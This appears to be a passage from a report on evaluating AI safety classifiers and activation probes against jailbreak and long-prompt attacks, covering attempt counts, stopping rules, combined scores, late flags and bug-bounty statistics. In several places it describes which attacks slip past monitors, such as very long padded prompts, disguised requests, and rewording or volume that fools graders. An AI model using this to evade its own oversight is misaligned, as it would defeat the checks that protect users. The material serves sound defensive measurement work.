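The number of attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is 1 − 0.95^T, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. Readers therefore need to know T to interpret a reported success rate.

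Repeated attempts are also the right baseline for judging whether adaptation helped. Kramár and colleagues gave an automated attacker ten turns to learn from its failures on each of 100 requests. It did worse than they estimated it would have by repeating its first attempt the same number of times. Skilled people may adapt much better than that program did, but without the baseline, evaluators could credit adaptation for successes that came from trying repeatedly.

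The team should decide on a stopping rule before testing begins. If testers stop at their first success, they show that the safeguards can fail but learn very little about how often. If the team extends an unsuccessful test until testers succeed, the final success rate is hard to compare with any other. Giving testers a fixed number of hours for each request avoids both problems.

If testers find no successful evasions, the evaluation should also report how much effort they put in. If successes came at a steady rate, finding none in 100 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one per 33 hours. But testers get better as they learn the system, so this bound applies only to the kind of effort they made.

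Publishing some details of the test would help attackers more than readers. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers share the full justification for their safeguards with relevant outside parties and consider publishing a redacted version. For a long-prompt test, the public version could give the input lengths, the conditions, the detector's error rates, and the testers' access, effort and stopping rule. The successful prompts and the token scores that show why they worked could go only to the developer and an independent reviewer. They can use this material to check the fix and to rerun the test when the model or a threshold changes.

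## What an evasion rate does and does not show

Suppose a team runs 1,000 harmful long prompts through a system. The detector raises an early alarm on 900 of them. The final verdict is unsafe for 360 of those 900 and for none of the other 100. The system blocks the 360 and passes the other 640 to the model, which gives a harmful answer to 200 and refuses or fails on the rest.

| Rate | Calculation | Question |
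|---|---|---|
| 10% never detected | 100 of 1,000 | How often does the detector fail to recognise the request? |
| 54% alarms lost | 540 of 1,000 | How often does a later step discard a correct alarm? |
| 64% classifier evasion | 640 of 1,000 | How often does a harmful prompt get a safe final verdict? |
| 20% end-to-end harm | 200 of 1,000 | How often does the user get a harmful answer? |

Only the 20% figure measures what users received. The 64% evasion rate is the sum of the 10% figure, which someone training the detector needs, and the 54% figure, which someone choosing the aggregation rule needs. A team can't tell from the total whether to work on the detector or the rule. The total is most useful to a team that plans to put the same classifier in front of another model, because all 640 evasions would produce harmful answers if that model complied with every request.

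Even a correctly labelled rate can mislead if the denominator is unclear. The system lost the alarm on 540 prompts, which is 54% of all prompts but 60% of those that set off an alarm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable or don't measure the right thing.

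The four rates also don't determine how much harm a latch would prevent. At most 100 of the 200 harmful answers can come from prompts that the detector never recognised, so at least 100 followed a lost alarm. A latch that kept every early alarm in force would therefore cut the end-to-end harm rate from 20% to between zero and 10%. If the model gives harmful answers at the same rate in both groups, the new rate would be about 3%. To find the actual rate, the team has to count the harmful answers in each group separately.

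### What the classifier prevented

The model might have refused some of the 360 blocked prompts even without the classifier. If it would have refused all of them, the harm rate without the classifier would also be 20%, and the classifier prevented no harmful answers. If it would have answered all of them, the rate would be 56%. The team can measure this rate by running the same prompts with blocking switched off.

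Sharma and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack their first system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier too lowered it to 0.5%.

The classifiers cut the share of these attacks that produced a harmful answer from 14% to 0.5%, which means they prevented about 96% of the harmful answers. This is a better measure of their contribution than the 99.5% of attacks that failed against the full system, because 84% failed even against a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think the success rate without safeguards was so low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

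### How a combined score hides the long attacks

Kramár and colleagues combined nine error rates into one test error to rank their Gemini probes. The plain attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3.03%, but their test errors are 3.53% and 2.64%. A reader who saw only the test errors would think the two probes were nearly equally good.

The weights explain how this happens. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security requests a weight of 2. The published totals fit this formula if the team first averaged the errors within each group. Five kinds of attack then share the weight of 5, so long attacks account for one part in 57. Missing all of them instead of none would raise the test error by only

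100 / 57 ≈ 1.75 percentage points

The selected probe's 85-point advantage on long attacks therefore contributes about 1.5 points. The probe loses about 0.7 of those by raising slightly more false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The team's first weighting gave long attacks even less influence on the test error. The attention probe missed 92.21% of them, yet its test error was 0.94%, close to the best probe's 0.87%. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed only 6.06% of long attacks but had a test error of 1.32%.

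A combined score is reasonable for choosing a threshold, but it assumes a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who discovers that long prompts work can send only long prompts. Against that attacker, the highest miss rate for any one kind of attack matters more than the average. That rate is 87.88% for the attention probe and 42.46% for the selected probe, which misses most often when another model has rewritten the request.

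The 87.88% corresponds to the 64% in the worked example, not the 20%, because the test on long attacks didn't include the model's answers.

### Flags that come too late

The rule for counting a successful defence can also make a system look safer. In the test where about 1.4% of attacks got past their probe, Cunningham and colleagues counted a flag at any point as a successful defence, even if it came in the last sentence of a full set of instructions. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

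Sharma and colleagues measured the size of this effect in an earlier system, which blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from attack attempts. For those blocked by the output classifier, they kept only the text before the flag, which is what a user would have seen, and had a language model grade it. The model graded 117 of these shortened outputs as harmful.

That is only 1.17% of the attempts, but the system had let through just 330 outputs. If all 330 were harmful, the late flags raise the number of failures by 35%. If some were harmless, the increase is larger. The lower a system's reported failure rate, the more a small number of late flags can raise it in relative terms.

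The 1.4% figure also comes from exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens. A 100-token request makes up 0.5% of a 20,000-token exchange but about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so the figure can't show whether an alarm would last through the payroll prompt.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Testers paid by Anthropic found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to its older pair of classifiers, or 0.0187 per thousand queries. In 226,000 queries to the newer exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt, they found two, or 0.0089 per thousand. The newer system therefore appears to be about twice as robust.

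With so few vulnerabilities, the comparison is weak. Suppose that both systems had the same true rate and that queries were independent. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities would then have a chance of 226/921, or about 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The chance that two or fewer would do so is

0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

Even if the two systems were equally robust, a gap this large in the newer one's favour would appear about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the newer system's rate runs from about one-twentieth to about twice the older system's rate.

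Results for two later designs make it more likely that the improvement is real. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to a two-stage cascade and one in 198,000 queries to the production system. Together, the three newer systems had eight in 993,000. If their true rate were the same as the older system's, a gap that large would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the systems were pooled after the results were known. Anthropic also changed the tests for the two later designs by raising the rewards, giving testers sample questions with grading criteria, and replacing four of the eight target questions.

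These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because queries aren't independent. A tester may spend thousands of queries developing one idea and then submit several versions of it. The number of queries counted also depends partly on the classifier being tested. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. A classifier that refuses less often could exclude more users, which would reduce the number of queries counted and raise its vulnerability rate.

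The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affects the comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier.

These rates also measure something different from the rates in the worked example. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack method that gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. That definition suits a project with many difficult steps, such as making a weapon, where an attacker needs reliable help throughout. Someone who wants to break into one payroll server may need only one good answer. A method that works on only one question isn't counted, so the figure of 0.0089 per thousand is not the chance of getting that answer.

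No one in the reward programme found a method that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found methods that worked across the target questions.

### When an evasion produces a poor answer

An attack that gets past a classifier may also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

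Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. If an attacker used the first attack to get technical instructions, many of the instructions could be wrong even though the classifier had failed completely. A classifier evasion rate would still count these cases as full successes.

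How much the errors matter depends on the task. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume a person completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest would complete a step 77% of the time on average. On those assumptions, the attacker has about a 7% chance of finishing a ten-step project, compared with 60% for someone who has full detail throughout.

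Sharma and colleagues point out that real attackers can notice a mistake in a model's answer and ask again. This is probably easier for someone attacking a computer system than for someone making a chemical, because a command that doesn't work often fails immediately and produces an error message. An inaccurate answer could therefore ruin an attempt to make a chemical but only delay a cyberattack.

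The GPQA results shouldn't be applied to every evasion, either. The two attacks differed by 17 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The payroll prompt doesn't disguise anything, so any loss would have to come from its length. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, long padding reduced some agents' abilities, by amounts that varied between models.

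The end-to-end harm rate only partly solves this problem, because a grader may reward an answer for sounding detailed. In the first test by Sharma and colleagues, the grader gave points for information that also appeared in an unprotected model's answers. The most successful testers mainly exploited this scoring system. Some reworded questions until they looked harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through volume.

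The result also depended on how much detail an answer needed to count as harmful. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten target questions when the cutoff was half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, but none contained answers to more than five when the cutoff was the same level of detail. The attacks and the system were the same in both cases, so a harm rate means little unless the reader knows the cutoff.

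### Synthetic filler

Kramár and colleagues filled their long prompts with public code that Gemini could recall, and these prompts were always close to the maximum length. Their results therefore don't show how detection changes between a few thousand tokens and 900,000. A detector can get worse and then better as the input grows, as some guard models did in LongGuard.

If Gemini can recall a piece of code, it probably saw that code during training. A company's private payroll software would be less familiar, and it might contain internal names, passwords and comments that public projects leave out. A probe that reads Gemini's activations could behave differently on such code, but it is hard to guess how. Unfamiliar code might cause more false alarms or make the request harder to detect.

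An evasion rate measured with synthetic filler is not a good estimate for ordinary users' prompts. It also isn't a worst case for attacks, because the researchers chose filler by a fixed procedure, while an attacker can try many kinds and keep whichever works best. If a detector misses 3% of attacks on average but 60% with one unusual kind of filler, an attacker who finds that kind will evade the detector 60% of the time.

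### Fixed test sets

A team can rerun a fixed set of attacks after every change. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests to check whether a new system has become weaker against one kind of attack while improving overall. But the result covers only the attacks in the set.

The largest attack set in the Gemini study applies publicly known methods to short harmful requests, giving 17,108 test prompts. The plain attention probe missed 2.40% of them, and the selected probe missed 2.41%. A team with only this set would have concluded that the two probes were equally good, despite their 85-point difference on long attacks. More prompts of the same kind would have made this wrong conclusion look more certain.

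The evasion rate depends on which questions are tested, even when the attacks are realistic. In the first test by Sharma and colleagues, only four reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A team could change its overall rate considerably by including more or fewer easy questions.

Reusing attacks from an older system biases a test in favour of the new one, because testers adjusted their prompts to the old system's weaknesses, not the new system's. When Sharma and colleagues replayed their stored prompts against an improved version of their classifiers, attack success was lower than with the version people had attacked. They caution that the result may not be representative, because the testers hadn't targeted the improved version.

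Developers can also fit their system to the test set without training on it. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of detectors by minimising attack success on the same exchanges they used to report results. The effect was probably small when combining a probe with a classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. They also warn that relying on synthetic tests can lead a team to overfit to a limited set of cases.

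Later testing of Anthropic's older design shows that results on a fixed test can differ greatly from what determined people find. Of 5,681 stored attacks using methods absent from the classifiers' training data, fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. People who later attacked a system with the same two-classifier design found the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities described above. Four of these let testers get answers to all eight target questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find them.
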